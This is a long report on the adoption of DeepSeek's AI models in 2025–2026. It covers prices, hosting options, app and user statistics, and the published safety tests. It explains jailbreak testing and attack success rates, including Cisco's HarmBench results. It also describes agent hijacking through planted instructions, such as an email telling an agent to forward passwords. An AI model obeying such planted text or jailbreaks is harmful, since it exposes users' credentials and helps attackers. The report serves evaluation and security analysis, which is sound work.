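# The adoption of DeepSeek's AI models despite failed safety and security tests, 2025–2026

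## What DeepSeek released and what the tests measure

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set it up in July 2023 with High-Flyer's money. The company builds large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes most of them for anyone to download. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched one of the best American models at a small fraction of the price. Within a week DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. In the same few weeks security researchers published tests in which R1 helped with requests it should have refused, and governments began to ban the app from official devices. Over the next 21 months use of DeepSeek's models grew in some channels and regions and shrank or stayed small in others.

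Reporters often mixed up different ways of using the models, different faults and different counts of users, so the news coverage can't show whether people read the warnings and chose the cheap model anyway.

### R1 and its price

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. This helps with mathematics, programming and other problems that take several stages. The leading model at the time was OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek (2025) described R1 in its release note as "on par with OpenAI-o1" in mathematics, code and reasoning. An outside analysis, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, also rated the two as level on benchmarks, the standard problem sets developers use to compare models.

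DeepSeek published R1 with open weights, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model. The model's MIT licence lets people copy, alter and sell it. DeepSeek also let others use R1's answers to train their own models. It did not publish the training data.

DeepSeek also charged less than OpenAI. Developers pay for a model by the token, a unit of text that is usually a short word or part of one (a million tokens is very roughly 750,000 English words). DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, the text a customer sends, and $2.19 per million output tokens, the text the model writes. In *DeepSeek Debrief*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) calculated that the output price was more than 90% below that of OpenAI's o1. They note that OpenAI had cut its flagship price by 80% by July 2025, which narrowed the gap. DeepSeek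 also kept cutting its prices. Its V4.1-Flash model of September 2026 costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak, and twice that at peak hours, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*.

### Three ways to use the models

The simplest way to use DeepSeek's models is through its own app, website or paid programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to DeepSeek's servers. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China and uses the data to train its models, among other purposes. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the policy's list of collected data, which includes prompts, uploaded files, chat history, IP address and device details. The law professor Christakis points out in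 *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the policy in force when the app launched in Europe did not state where the data went. DeepSeek added the location of its servers on 14 February 2025. The current policy does not cover people who use other developers' apps built on DeepSeek's API. Those developers are responsible for informing their users, so a person can send text to DeepSeek's servers without ever seeing DeepSeek's name.

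The second way to use the models is through a third-party host, a company that runs the open weights on its own servers and sells access. Microsoft's Azure cloud is one of many hosts, most of them smaller. Users' text goes to the host, under the host's contract and the law where its servers are located, and DeepSeek receives none of it. A host can also put its own filters in front of the model.

An organisation can also run the weights itself, in which case the text stays on machines it controls. Those machines may be rented. The US Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), worked this way when it examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April 2026: CAISI (2026) ran the weights on cloud processors. (CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST, which has since renamed it. The new name heads NIST's *Center for Advancing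 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

The full models are far too big for a home computer. Along with R1, DeepSeek released six "distilled" models for less powerful machines, which it made by training other developers' smaller open models on R1's output. Someone who says they run R1 on a laptop almost certainly has one of these, and a test of the full R1 does not automatically apply to it. People who run a model at home also risk downloading an altered copy. According to Christakis, the security firm Protect AI found nothing wrong with the official R1 weights but found altered versions, uploaded by others, that could run arbitrary code when loaded.

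### Four kinds of finding

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) summarized part of the evaluation as greater vulnerability to hacking. "Hacking" here covers at least two findings with different victims, and CAISI also had a separate finding on political content. Faults in DeepSeek's app and servers are a separate problem that no test of a model can detect.

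A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it was trained to refuse. Testers take a list of such requests, such as how to write ransomware, and apply one or more known tricks to each. They then report the attack success rate, the share of requests for which a jailbreak worked. The attacker is the user, and the victims are mostly outsiders, such as people targeted by the ransomware or fraud. An employer suffers mainly if it offers the model to the public and a stranger gets it to say something offensive. A company that uses a model to sort invoices has little selfish reason to mind a bad jailbreak score.

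In its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI also cautions that its tests cover only prompt-based jailbreaks, and that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. A determined criminal with the weights can retrain the model not to refuse, without a jailbreak. The scores are therefore more informative about casual misuse and misuse through a service hosted by someone else.

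An agent is a model with tools, such as a browser, an email account or the ability to run code, that it uses to carry out a task. In agent hijacking, by CAISI's definition, an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, if an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's email and one message contains a line telling it to forward the employee's passwords, a hijacked agent forwards them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in CAISI's simulated tests.

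Hijacking, technically called indirect prompt injection, harms the user and the user's employer, who are the people choosing the model. Like jailbreaking, it uses text to make a model behave in ways its makers did not intend, but a jailbreaker writes that text on purpose, while the victim of a hijacking has usually never seen it. The risk also depends on the tools the model can use. It is low for someone who only chats with the model and high for a firm that connects the same model to its email.

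**Weak security and data handling.** These faults lie in DeepSeek's app, servers and policies. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the public internet, with more than a million lines of chat histories and secret access keys. Such exposure harms users, and also employers whose staff paste in company documents. Many governments banned DeepSeek partly out of concern about Chinese state access to stored data. A US Homeland Security Department order against DeepSeek, which became public in October 2026, warned of data transfer to China and also that the models themselves "may contain malware", according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Protect AI's clean scan of the official R1 weights is evidence against the malware warning for that early model, but such a scan would not detect a model trained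 to misbehave on a secret cue.

**Political censorship.** CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. This harms users who rely on the answers and anyone who reads what those users then write. CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's website, so it could tell that the pattern came from the model and not from a filter on the service. The amount of censorship may depend heavily on the language of the question. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic, so an English-speaking tester could easily miss most of it. In the same assessment, CAISI named R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, as the most censored Chinese model it had tested up to then.

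Christakis stresses that moving from DeepSeek's own service to a third-party host or one's own machine solves the data problem but not the other faults. This complicates the idea of adoption "despite" the findings. A bank that reads about the exposed database Wiz found and installs the weights on its own servers has acted on a published warning, yet the statistics still count it as a new user of DeepSeek.

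### Four measures of adoption

App downloads made headlines in January 2025. App stores rank apps largely by how fast they gain new installations, so an app can top the chart while a rival has many times more regular users. Download totals also include people who tried the app once and deleted it, and leave out people who use only the website.

The number of active users, meaning people who open an app or site in a given week or month, is a better measure of regular use. But the estimates come from commercial tracking firms, and Zhou and colleagues warn that those firms track Chinese use poorly, so the figures understate DeepSeek's reach. The figures also exclude everyone who uses the models through a third-party host or on their own machine, which can reverse the apparent trend. By mid-2025, the same analysts found, traffic to DeepSeek's website was lower than at R1's release, while use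 of its models on third-party hosts had risen nearly twentyfold.

People download model weights mostly from Hugging Face, the main site on which developers share models. CAISI compares models by their downloads there one month after release. The count is public and easy to compare, but one download can serve thousands of people if a hosting company made it, or none if the person who made it never got the model to run. Some automated systems also inflate the count by downloading the same files each time they start a new server. Downloads of weights also get mistaken for downloads of the chatbot app. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing sites rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Christakis writes that "DeepSeek's downloads increased 960%" while regulators were pressing hardest, right beside figures for the chatbot's market share. This may well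 be the same figure as NIST's, but a reader would naturally take it to mean the app.

Token counts measure how much work models do, and spending measures how much customers pay. The most quoted source is OpenRouter, a platform that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models from different companies and publishes the totals. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) drew on 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. A model developer's token share is its percentage of all tokens on such a platform. In the week to 25 October 2026, one version of V4.1-Flash handled 33.6 trillion of OpenRouter's 188 trillion tokens, or about 18%, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter's totals leave out most of the market. The same article lists the omissions as model developers' own APIs, the big clouds, models on private machines,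 and consumer apps.

Token counts also don't measure spending. Yicai Global reports that non-Chinese models still took the larger share of spending on OpenRouter. On 1 August 2026 the coding platform OpenCode put 8 trillion tokens through DeepSeek's V4 Flash, 5 trillion of them in free trials, according to *超7万亿！DeepSeek V4 Flash单周调用量登顶全球第一* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Token counts also overstate the use of wordier models. The Chinese business reporter 宋 (2026), in *是美国的4.7倍！中国AI大模型周调用量连续二十一周领跑*, cites tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in which V4.1-Flash wrote about 89,000 output tokens per task, against 62,000 for its predecessor, so the same work adds 44% more output to the token count. DeepSeek had lowered the off-peak output price from 4.5 to 4 yuan per million tokens, but the output cost of an average task still rose from about 0.28 to 0.36 yuan. Measuring use by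 spending instead understates the use of cheap models and leaves out free and self-hosted use.

### Main events, January 2025 to October 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 under the MIT licence |
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's app leads Apple's US chart of free apps |
| Late January 2025 | Security firms publish the first jailbreaks of R1; Wiz reports the open database |
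| Late January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority bans DeepSeek's service |
| February 2025 | DeepSeek suspends its service in South Korea, and resumes it within ten weeks |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1-0528 |
| June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner asks Apple and Google to remove the app; both decline |
| 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek releases V3.1 |
| 30 September 2025 | NIST publishes CAISI's evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 |
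| 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek releases a preview of V4, including V4 Pro |
| 1 May 2026 | CAISI publishes its evaluation of V4 Pro |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash |
| 19 October 2026 | The US Homeland Security Department publishes a notice ordering DeepSeek's removal from civilian agencies' systems |

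## The rise of the DeepSeek app and its later decline

DeepSeek's app has fewer users in 2026 than at its peak in early 2025, though far more than in the week it became famous. Most of them live in China, where the Chinese research firm QuestMobile counted 130 million monthly users in May 2026 (TechNode, 2026). That put the app, which had ranked first a year earlier, third in China behind ByteDance's Doubao with 382 million and Alibaba's Qwen with 167 million.

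Another tracking firm, Xsignal, reports higher totals than QuestMobile (529 million for Doubao in July), so the two firms' numbers can't be combined into one series. Using Xsignal's data, 杜 and 罗 (2026) put DeepSeek at 139 million monthly users in July 2026 in *AI App月报*. That was down 15.9%, or about 26 million people, from June, the app's worst month of the year up to then. The whole market was cooling, and 13 of the 20 largest AI apps shrank in July. School holidays may explain part of this, since a study app from the Doubao family lost 40% of its users. But Kimi, a rival Chinese chatbot, grew by 62% that month after its maker released a new model.

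The remaining users spend a lot of time in the app. In September 2026 the average user opened it 65.9 times and spent 136.7 minutes in it, the longest of any AI app in QuestMobile's sample, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). Time per user had risen 9.5% since June, while Doubao's had fallen 7.8%. This average also rises when casual users leave, so the increase doesn't prove that DeepSeek was winning people back.

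The website still draws visitors from well beyond China. The Decoder, citing a ranking by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lists it as the fourth most visited AI site in the world in January 2026. The ranking, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), attributes 33.5% of the site's traffic to China, 7.1% to Russia and 6.6% to the United States. DeepSeek has since added Harness, an agent platform separate from the chatbot, which had 1.54 million daily users in early November by the company's own count (Zhang, 2026, *DeepSeek Harness reports over 1.5 million daily active users*).

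### From launch to No. 1

DeepSeek released the app on 10 January 2025, according to the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, cited in Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Some accounts, including a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (2025), give the release date as 25 January, which can't be right because Appfigures, another tracking firm, estimated a million downloads by Friday 24 January.

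DeepSeek released the app ten days before R1, and it ran on V3, an earlier model. It drew little attention at first. On 18 January it ranked 132nd among iPhone productivity apps in India, according to Business Standard's *Disruptive China's AI DeepSeek most downloaded app on Apple iOS in India*. Downloads rose sharply after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January.

Most early downloads came from outside the United States. According to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*, China accounted for 35% of iPhone downloads and the United States for 15%, or roughly 99,000, by 23 January. On Google Play, the main store for Android phones outside China, Algeria had the most downloads, followed by Egypt and the United States. The firm's analyst checked the numbers twice because he found this ranking so odd.

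On Friday 24 January the app ranked about 31st among free apps on Apple's US chart and 133rd on Google's. Its daily users that Friday and Saturday were more than double those of the same days a week earlier. On Sunday it was second on Apple's US chart, just below ChatGPT, and it reached first place later that day. By Monday morning it led the chart in the United States and 51 other countries, and Appfigures put total downloads at 2.6 million. Sensor Tower estimated that over 80% of all downloads had come in the previous seven days, the week after R1's release. Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play* gives these figures. It also reports that shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% on Monday, wiping some $593 billion off its value, and this news gave the app enormous free publicity.

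On the same Monday, DeepSeek restricted new registrations from outside China, blaming "large-scale malicious" attacks on its service. Counts of foreign users over the next few days may therefore understate demand. The app still rose from 102nd on India's iPhone chart on 25 January to first on 27 January, and it took first place on Google's US chart on 28 January. By the beginning of February it had been the most downloaded app in 140 markets, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India* (2025). Appfigures, which excludes China's third-party app stores, attributed 15.6% of downloads since launch to India, the largest share of any country in the stores it tracks.

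Bloomberg also reports Sensor Tower's estimate of 16 million downloads in the app's first 18 days, compared with 9 million for ChatGPT's app at its launch. Counted from 10 January, those 18 days ended on 27 January, when Appfigures' estimate was 2.6 million. Neither firm describes a difference in method that would explain this sixfold gap, though Sensor Tower may have started its count some days after the release. DeepSeek's own claim of 10 million users in 20 days, which a16z repeats, falls between the two estimates. The rankings are more dependable than the totals because both firms agree on them.

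### Downloads after the first safety reports

The app reached the top of Apple's US chart on 26 January, before security researchers began to publish their findings. Wiz reported the open database on 29 January, and on 31 January the networking company Cisco published the best-known early jailbreak test, in which R1 refused none of the prompts. The app's climb therefore isn't evidence that people read the findings and ignored them.

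The early climb accounts for only a small part of the downloads. *Tech Giants Drive Rapid Growth for Generative AI Apps in 2025* (Briskman, 2025) gives Sensor Tower's total as 127 million by the end of June 2025. Even if all 16 million of the early downloads came before the first safety report, about seven in eight came afterwards. Briskman also reports that DeepSeek had more downloads in its first six months than any other generative AI app, including ChatGPT, had in its own first six.

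Download data can't show whether people who installed DeepSeek knew about the safety and security warnings, but daily figures for each country could offer some evidence. These figures would show whether installations dropped just after a report came out, and whether they dropped more where newspapers covered it. A comparison with another hit app of the same age would also help, since downloads of any hit fall off after a few weeks. The published figures are mostly rankings and monthly or quarterly totals, which are too coarse for this test.

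Rough figures show no sign of a drop in the app's use. *Experts Flag Security, Privacy Risks in DeepSeek AI App* (Krebs on Security, 2025) reported that the app sent some user data to Chinese companies without encryption, but also that on 6 February it was still among the three most downloaded free apps for both Apple and Google devices. a16z estimated that in February it was also the second most used AI app on phones, with 15% as many users as ChatGPT. Its users opened it slightly more often and for slightly longer than users of Perplexity and Claude, two American rivals, so they were not just people who tried it once.

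Monthly users kept rising into the spring, from 33.7 million in January (KrASIA, *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January*) to 54 million by April, according to Sensor Tower data published by the investment firm BOND. Of the April users, 9.2% were in Russia, 6.9% in India and 4.4% in the United States.

The United States supplied 15% of downloads in late January, according to Sensor Tower, but had only 4.4% of users by April. India's share also fell by more than half, from 15.6% of downloads, according to Appfigures, to 6.9% of users. American newspapers covered the security findings heavily, but the fall in India suggests that the warnings may not explain the American decline. The simplest explanation is that many people in both countries tried a famous new app and went back to ChatGPT.

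Some organisations acted on the findings at once, and Bloomberg reported in early February that hundreds of companies and government contractors had blocked DeepSeek. Blocking it on office computers has little effect on the app charts, because employees can still install the app on their own phones. Privacy regulators had a more visible effect on downloads in at least two countries. In Italy the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in late January, after the data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. In South Korea about 1.2 million people used DeepSeek in the fourth week of January, more than any other chatbot except ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press. In mid-February DeepSeek removed the app from the country's stores while it dealt with the privacy regulator. New downloads stopped in both countries because the app was unavailable, so the halt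 is not evidence of what users thought of the regulators' concerns.

### The decline during 2025

In their July 2025 analysis, Zhou and colleagues found that the app's share of the chatbot market had fallen after the initial spike, and that visits to DeepSeek's website had dropped below their level at R1's release while visits to the other leading chatbots had grown. A month later, Moore and Zhao (2025) reported in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* that use on phones was 22% below its peak and website visits were more than 40% below their February peak.

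The app's average monthly downloads also fell in China, from 81.1 million in the first quarter to 22.6 million in the second, a drop of 72%, according to QuestMobile. Monthly users fell by only 9%, to 170 million, and DeepSeek remained the most used AI app in the country, according to tech360.tv (2025). By August, Doubao had overtaken DeepSeek, which had 143 million monthly users, according to Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*.

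The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* wrongly applies to China a widely repeated SemiAnalysis figure, a fall in DeepSeek's usage rate from 7.2% to about 3%. SemiAnalysis has little data on Chinese use, and DeepSeek's 170 million monthly users are more than 3% of the Chinese market.

The counts of monthly users differ so much because the firms see different parts of the world:

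| Period | Monthly users | Area | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 33.7 million | Worldwide | KrASIA |
| April 2025 | 54 million | Worldwide, with much of China missing | Sensor Tower, in BOND |
| April to June 2025 | 170 million | Mainland China | QuestMobile, in tech360.tv |
| August 2025 | 143 million | Mainland China | QuestMobile, in Chow |
| May 2026 | 130 million | China | QuestMobile, in TechNode |
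| July 2026 | 139 million | China | Xsignal, in 杜 and 罗 |

Sensor Tower's estimate of 54 million users relies on the Apple and Google app stores, which most Android phones in China don't use. About a third of those users were in China, leaving about 36 million elsewhere. QuestMobile counted 170 million users in China. Together, these figures suggest that roughly four in five of the app's users in the spring of 2025 were in China, though the estimate is rough because the two firms use different methods. The concern that chats would be sent to China therefore did not apply to most of the app's users.

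Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall in use to the quality of DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek handles many users' requests together on the same processors, so each processor produces more tokens an hour and each token is cheaper, but every user waits longer for an answer. In May 2025, developers who bought access to R1 from DeepSeek waited many seconds for the first token. Azure charged 2.5 times as much and began its answer 25 seconds sooner, while small hosts such as Parasail and Friendli charged $2 to $4 per million tokens with almost no wait.

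DeepSeek also limited the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, to 64,000 tokens, or about 48,000 English words. This was one of the smallest windows any major provider offered, and it ruled out tasks such as working through a large body of code. Two other hosts, Lambda and Nebius, offered windows more than 2.5 times as large for the same price.

Zhou and colleagues argue that DeepSeek chose to run a poor service so that it could keep as much of its computing power as possible for research. US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. DeepSeek could leave other companies to serve its models, and their use of those models was growing fast at the time.

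This explains developers' behaviour better than that of people using the free app, because all the comparisons of price, waiting time and context window come from OpenRouter, where developers buy access. Someone who gets tired of a slow free chatbot switches to ChatGPT or Doubao rather than Parasail, and may have different reasons for leaving. According to tech360.tv's summary of QuestMobile's report, Chinese users were switching to apps made for schoolwork and office tasks. The Asia Business Daily mentions complaints about quality and the delay of R2, the expected successor to R1.

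None of these accounts measures an effect of safety or privacy concerns. Zhou and colleagues don't mention either, but they study chips and prices and didn't survey users, so the omission is only weak evidence that such concerns didn't matter. Comparing China with other countries provides slightly stronger evidence. QuestMobile's percentages imply that DeepSeek's monthly users in China fell by about 23% from the first quarter of 2025 to August. Moore and Zhao report a 22% fall on phones, based on Sensor Tower data, which mostly cover users outside China. If fear of Chinese data collection had driven many people away, the app should have lost noticeably more users abroad, but on phones it apparently didn't.

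Traffic to DeepSeek's website fell by over 40%. China's share of that traffic rose from 21% in January 2025 to 33.5% in January 2026, while the American share fell from 9% to 6.6%, so the site lost a larger proportion of its foreign visitors than of its Chinese ones. Privacy worries could be one reason. Another could be that foreigners had access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which China blocks or restricts.

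### Where people use DeepSeek

The best-known estimates of DeepSeek's market share by country come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). For the second half of 2025, it estimates 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, with low shares in North America and Europe. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, an Associated Press story, adds about 25% for Iran, 23% for Syria, and 11% to 14% for a group of African countries including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger.

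Microsoft bases its estimates on telemetry, the usage data that its software sends back from people's devices. It removes personal details, adds up the data by country, and adjusts the totals for how common different devices and operating systems are, how many people are online, and population size. The company describes this method for its estimates of AI use in general, but doesn't explain how it estimates a single chatbot's share.

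The Chinese figure is especially hard to believe as a share of all users. QuestMobile's numbers imply that about 269 million people used China's AI apps in May 2025. DeepSeek had 143 million users that August, about half that number, and Doubao had more. Microsoft probably has much better data on desktop computers than on phones, and Doubao is mainly a phone app. The estimates for Belarus, Cuba and Russia may have the same bias, so they are more reliable as a ranking of countries than as exact percentages. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and has banned its employees from using the app, but publishing a ranking of where DeepSeek is popular would be an unlikely way to discredit it.

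DeepSeek's half of the market in Belarus and Cuba amounted to few users because both countries had low AI use overall. Its share in the United States is low, but the country is so large, and uses AI so much, that it was still the third biggest source of visits to DeepSeek's website in January 2026.

American chatbots are hard to get in all the countries at the top. Moore notes that Western sanctions have restricted access to US AI tools in Russia since 2022. China admits only chatbots whose makers register, store data in the country and follow its censorship rules. Microsoft says American chatbots are also hard to get in Iran, Cuba and Belarus. DeepSeek's safety record is unlikely to have sent many people in these countries to ChatGPT, because it was unavailable there except to people willing to get around the restrictions.

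DeepSeek's chatbot is also free, which Microsoft argues mattered most where people have little money or no credit card to pay for a subscription. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Chinese companies promoted the chatbot there, and Huawei worked with telecom operators to offer it. The Associated Press story links DeepSeek's popularity in many countries to its place as the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers. This is a correlation, and Huawei phones sell best in countries with close ties to China, which may themselves explain some of DeepSeek's popularity. But people whose phones come with DeepSeek may use it without comparing its safety or price with those of other chatbots.

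Israel and South Korea had almost no DeepSeek use by late 2025. Microsoft attributes this to rival products that already served people there well. South Korea had 1.2 million DeepSeek users before the regulator intervened, so the pause in downloads may also have reduced use, but ChatGPT grew so fast there in 2025 that it is impossible to tell by how much.

AI use has kept growing in several of the countries where DeepSeek is strong. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of working-age people who use any AI tool has risen since the first half of 2025 by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia. If DeepSeek kept its share of AI users in those countries, it gained users there while losing them in China.

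## The first jailbreak tests of R1, early 2025

Five days after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US chart, Cisco reported that it had jailbroken R1 on all 50 of the harmful requests it tried. Headlines reported the 100% success rate, but a chart in Cisco's post also put Meta's Llama 3.1 at 96%. R1 did much worse than the best American models but only slightly worse than the weakest.

### How Cisco tested R1

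The testers worked at Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco bought in 2024, and at the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests that researchers use to compare models' safeguards. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists HarmBench's seven categories as cybercrime, misinformation, chemical weapons, copyright violations, harassment, illegal activities and general harm.

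An automated program then looked for a jailbreak for each request. Software sorted the replies into refusals and answers, and people checked the jailbreaks it counted as successful. The testers set each model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, to 0. At 0, a model gives much the same reply each time, so others could repeat the test. The whole assessment cost less than $50.

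R1's 100% score came from 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, to which Cisco's program added jailbreak tricks, so it doesn't mean that R1 helps anyone who plainly asks for something harmful. Some reports blurred this, including *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025), which described the 50 requests as common jailbreak prompts.

Cisco ran the same test on five other models. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 26% for OpenAI's o1 (Cisco tested the preview version) and 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* (Tangermann), among others, gives 96% for Llama 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86%, but TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributes that figure to "GPT 1.5 Pro", which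 doesn't exist. The figure for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro comes from a weaker source, HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, which gives the wrong rate for Claude, but the Gemini figure falls within the range SecurityWeek reports.

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
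| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

Cisco published the rates without the last column. The intervals follow from the counts by the standard exact method for proportions.

### What 50 requests can show

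The 50 requests are a sample, and a different 50 would have given slightly different scores. If Cisco's program could jailbreak R1 on 96% of all such requests, it would still succeed on all 50 about 13% of the time (0.96⁵⁰), so a 100% score would not be very surprising. The chance would be under 3% if the true rate were 93%, and about 0.5% if it were 90%. The 95% interval runs from about 93% to 100% because it excludes the rates that would make the observed result very unlikely.

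The comparison with Llama comes down to two requests, the only ones on which either model held out. If the two models were equally vulnerable, both of those requests would belong to the same model about half the time by luck alone. Nobody can conclude from this test that R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama. GPT-4o held out on seven requests and R1 on none, and between two equal models chance would produce a split that lopsided only about once in 80 tests. That is fairly good evidence that R1 was worse than GPT-4o, though Cisco compared R1 with five rivals, and a fluke somewhere becomes likelier with every comparison. The gaps to Gemini, Claude and o1-preview are far too large for chance. (Claude and o1-preview can't be ranked against each other, since 18 and 13 out of 50 are too close.)

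CX Today read the chart in much the same way, reporting that R1 did not perform considerably worse than Llama and GPT-4o. Cisco's summary contrasted R1 with "other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance". Among those models, Llama resisted two of the 50 requests.

Testing all 400 HarmBench requests would have cost less than $400 at the same price per request. If R1 had complied with every one, the estimate of its compliance rate would have been above 99%.

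The intervals account only for sampling error, not for the choice of attack, which can matter more. In one table of *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test set, the attack success rates for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo range from 0.6% to 12% depending on the attack. Cisco's program reached 86% on GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which suggests a much stronger attack. A strong attack helps identify which models can resist at all, but it ranks weak models poorly because its success rate is near 100% on all of them.

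In 2026, Cisco tested 15 closed models, whose weights are not public, using attacks that took one message and attacks spread over a conversation. One-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and the longer ones between 8% and 88%. For eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. The longer attacks worked much better than one-message attacks on Gemini 3 Pro but worse on Amazon's Nova models, so a buyer who looked at only one score could have picked the wrong model.

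A successful jailbreak doesn't always produce a harmful reply. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) counted both the attacks that technically worked and those whose replies contained something an attacker could use. GPT-4o scored 60.9% on the technical count and 45.8% on the harm count. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% and 0%, because the replies counted as technical successes were harmless reinterpretations, educational text with warnings, or refusals. A purchasing team that relied on the technical rate would think Claude was two-thirds as bad as GPT-4o. Cisco staff verified that R1's jailbreaks were real, but Cisco published no rating of how useful the replies were.

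Cisco also had a commercial interest in the results. Its post likens the method to the testing in AI Defense, a Cisco product that checks companies' AI models for weaknesses, and stresses the importance of third-party guardrails, which are filters that another company places between a model and its users. This is a reason to be sceptical of the post's interpretations, but a weaker reason to doubt the count of 50, because DeepSeek, which had the opposite interest, later published a similar figure for its own model.

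### Other tests in early 2025

At least two other security firms reached the same conclusion about R1 at about the same time. Enkrypt AI found that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output, according to Capacity Media. In Cisco's test, R1 failed just under four times as often as o1-preview. Enkrypt's ratio doesn't show how often either model failed, but it means o1 failed on no more than about 9% of Enkrypt's requests, so Enkrypt must have used easier attacks than Cisco, different requests or both.

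The other firm, Adversa AI, got R1 to give instructions for making a bomb and for hot-wiring a car, according to Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*. TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking* quotes Adversa's chief executive, Alex Polyakov, who said that every method the firm tried had worked and that many had been public for years. SecurityWeek reported that other models' makers had already dealt with some of these old methods. These failures are more damaging to DeepSeek than Cisco's score because they show that it skipped work its competitors had done, whereas a new and powerful attack may beat almost any developer. Polyakov also told Wired that every model can be broken with enough effort, as Tangermann reports.

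NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested the accuracy of DeepSeek's chatbot rather than its resistance to jailbreaks. When presented with false claims, the chatbot debunked them only 17% of the time, Fortune (2025) reported on 29 January. Its 83% failure rate put it tenth among the 11 chatbots NewsGuard had tested. NewsGuard explained this partly by the chatbot's claim to have no information from after October 2023. Such failures affect honest users who ask about the news. Journalists often placed this result beside the similar-looking jailbreak percentages, but a chatbot could do badly on one test and well on the other.

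Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, tested whether the DeepSeek model would produce information about biological weapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Schneider (2025) in a *ChinaTalk* interview published on 5 February that the model had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information" and did worse than basically any other model the company had tested. He added that he didn't think current models were literally dangerous in this way, though they might be within a year or two.

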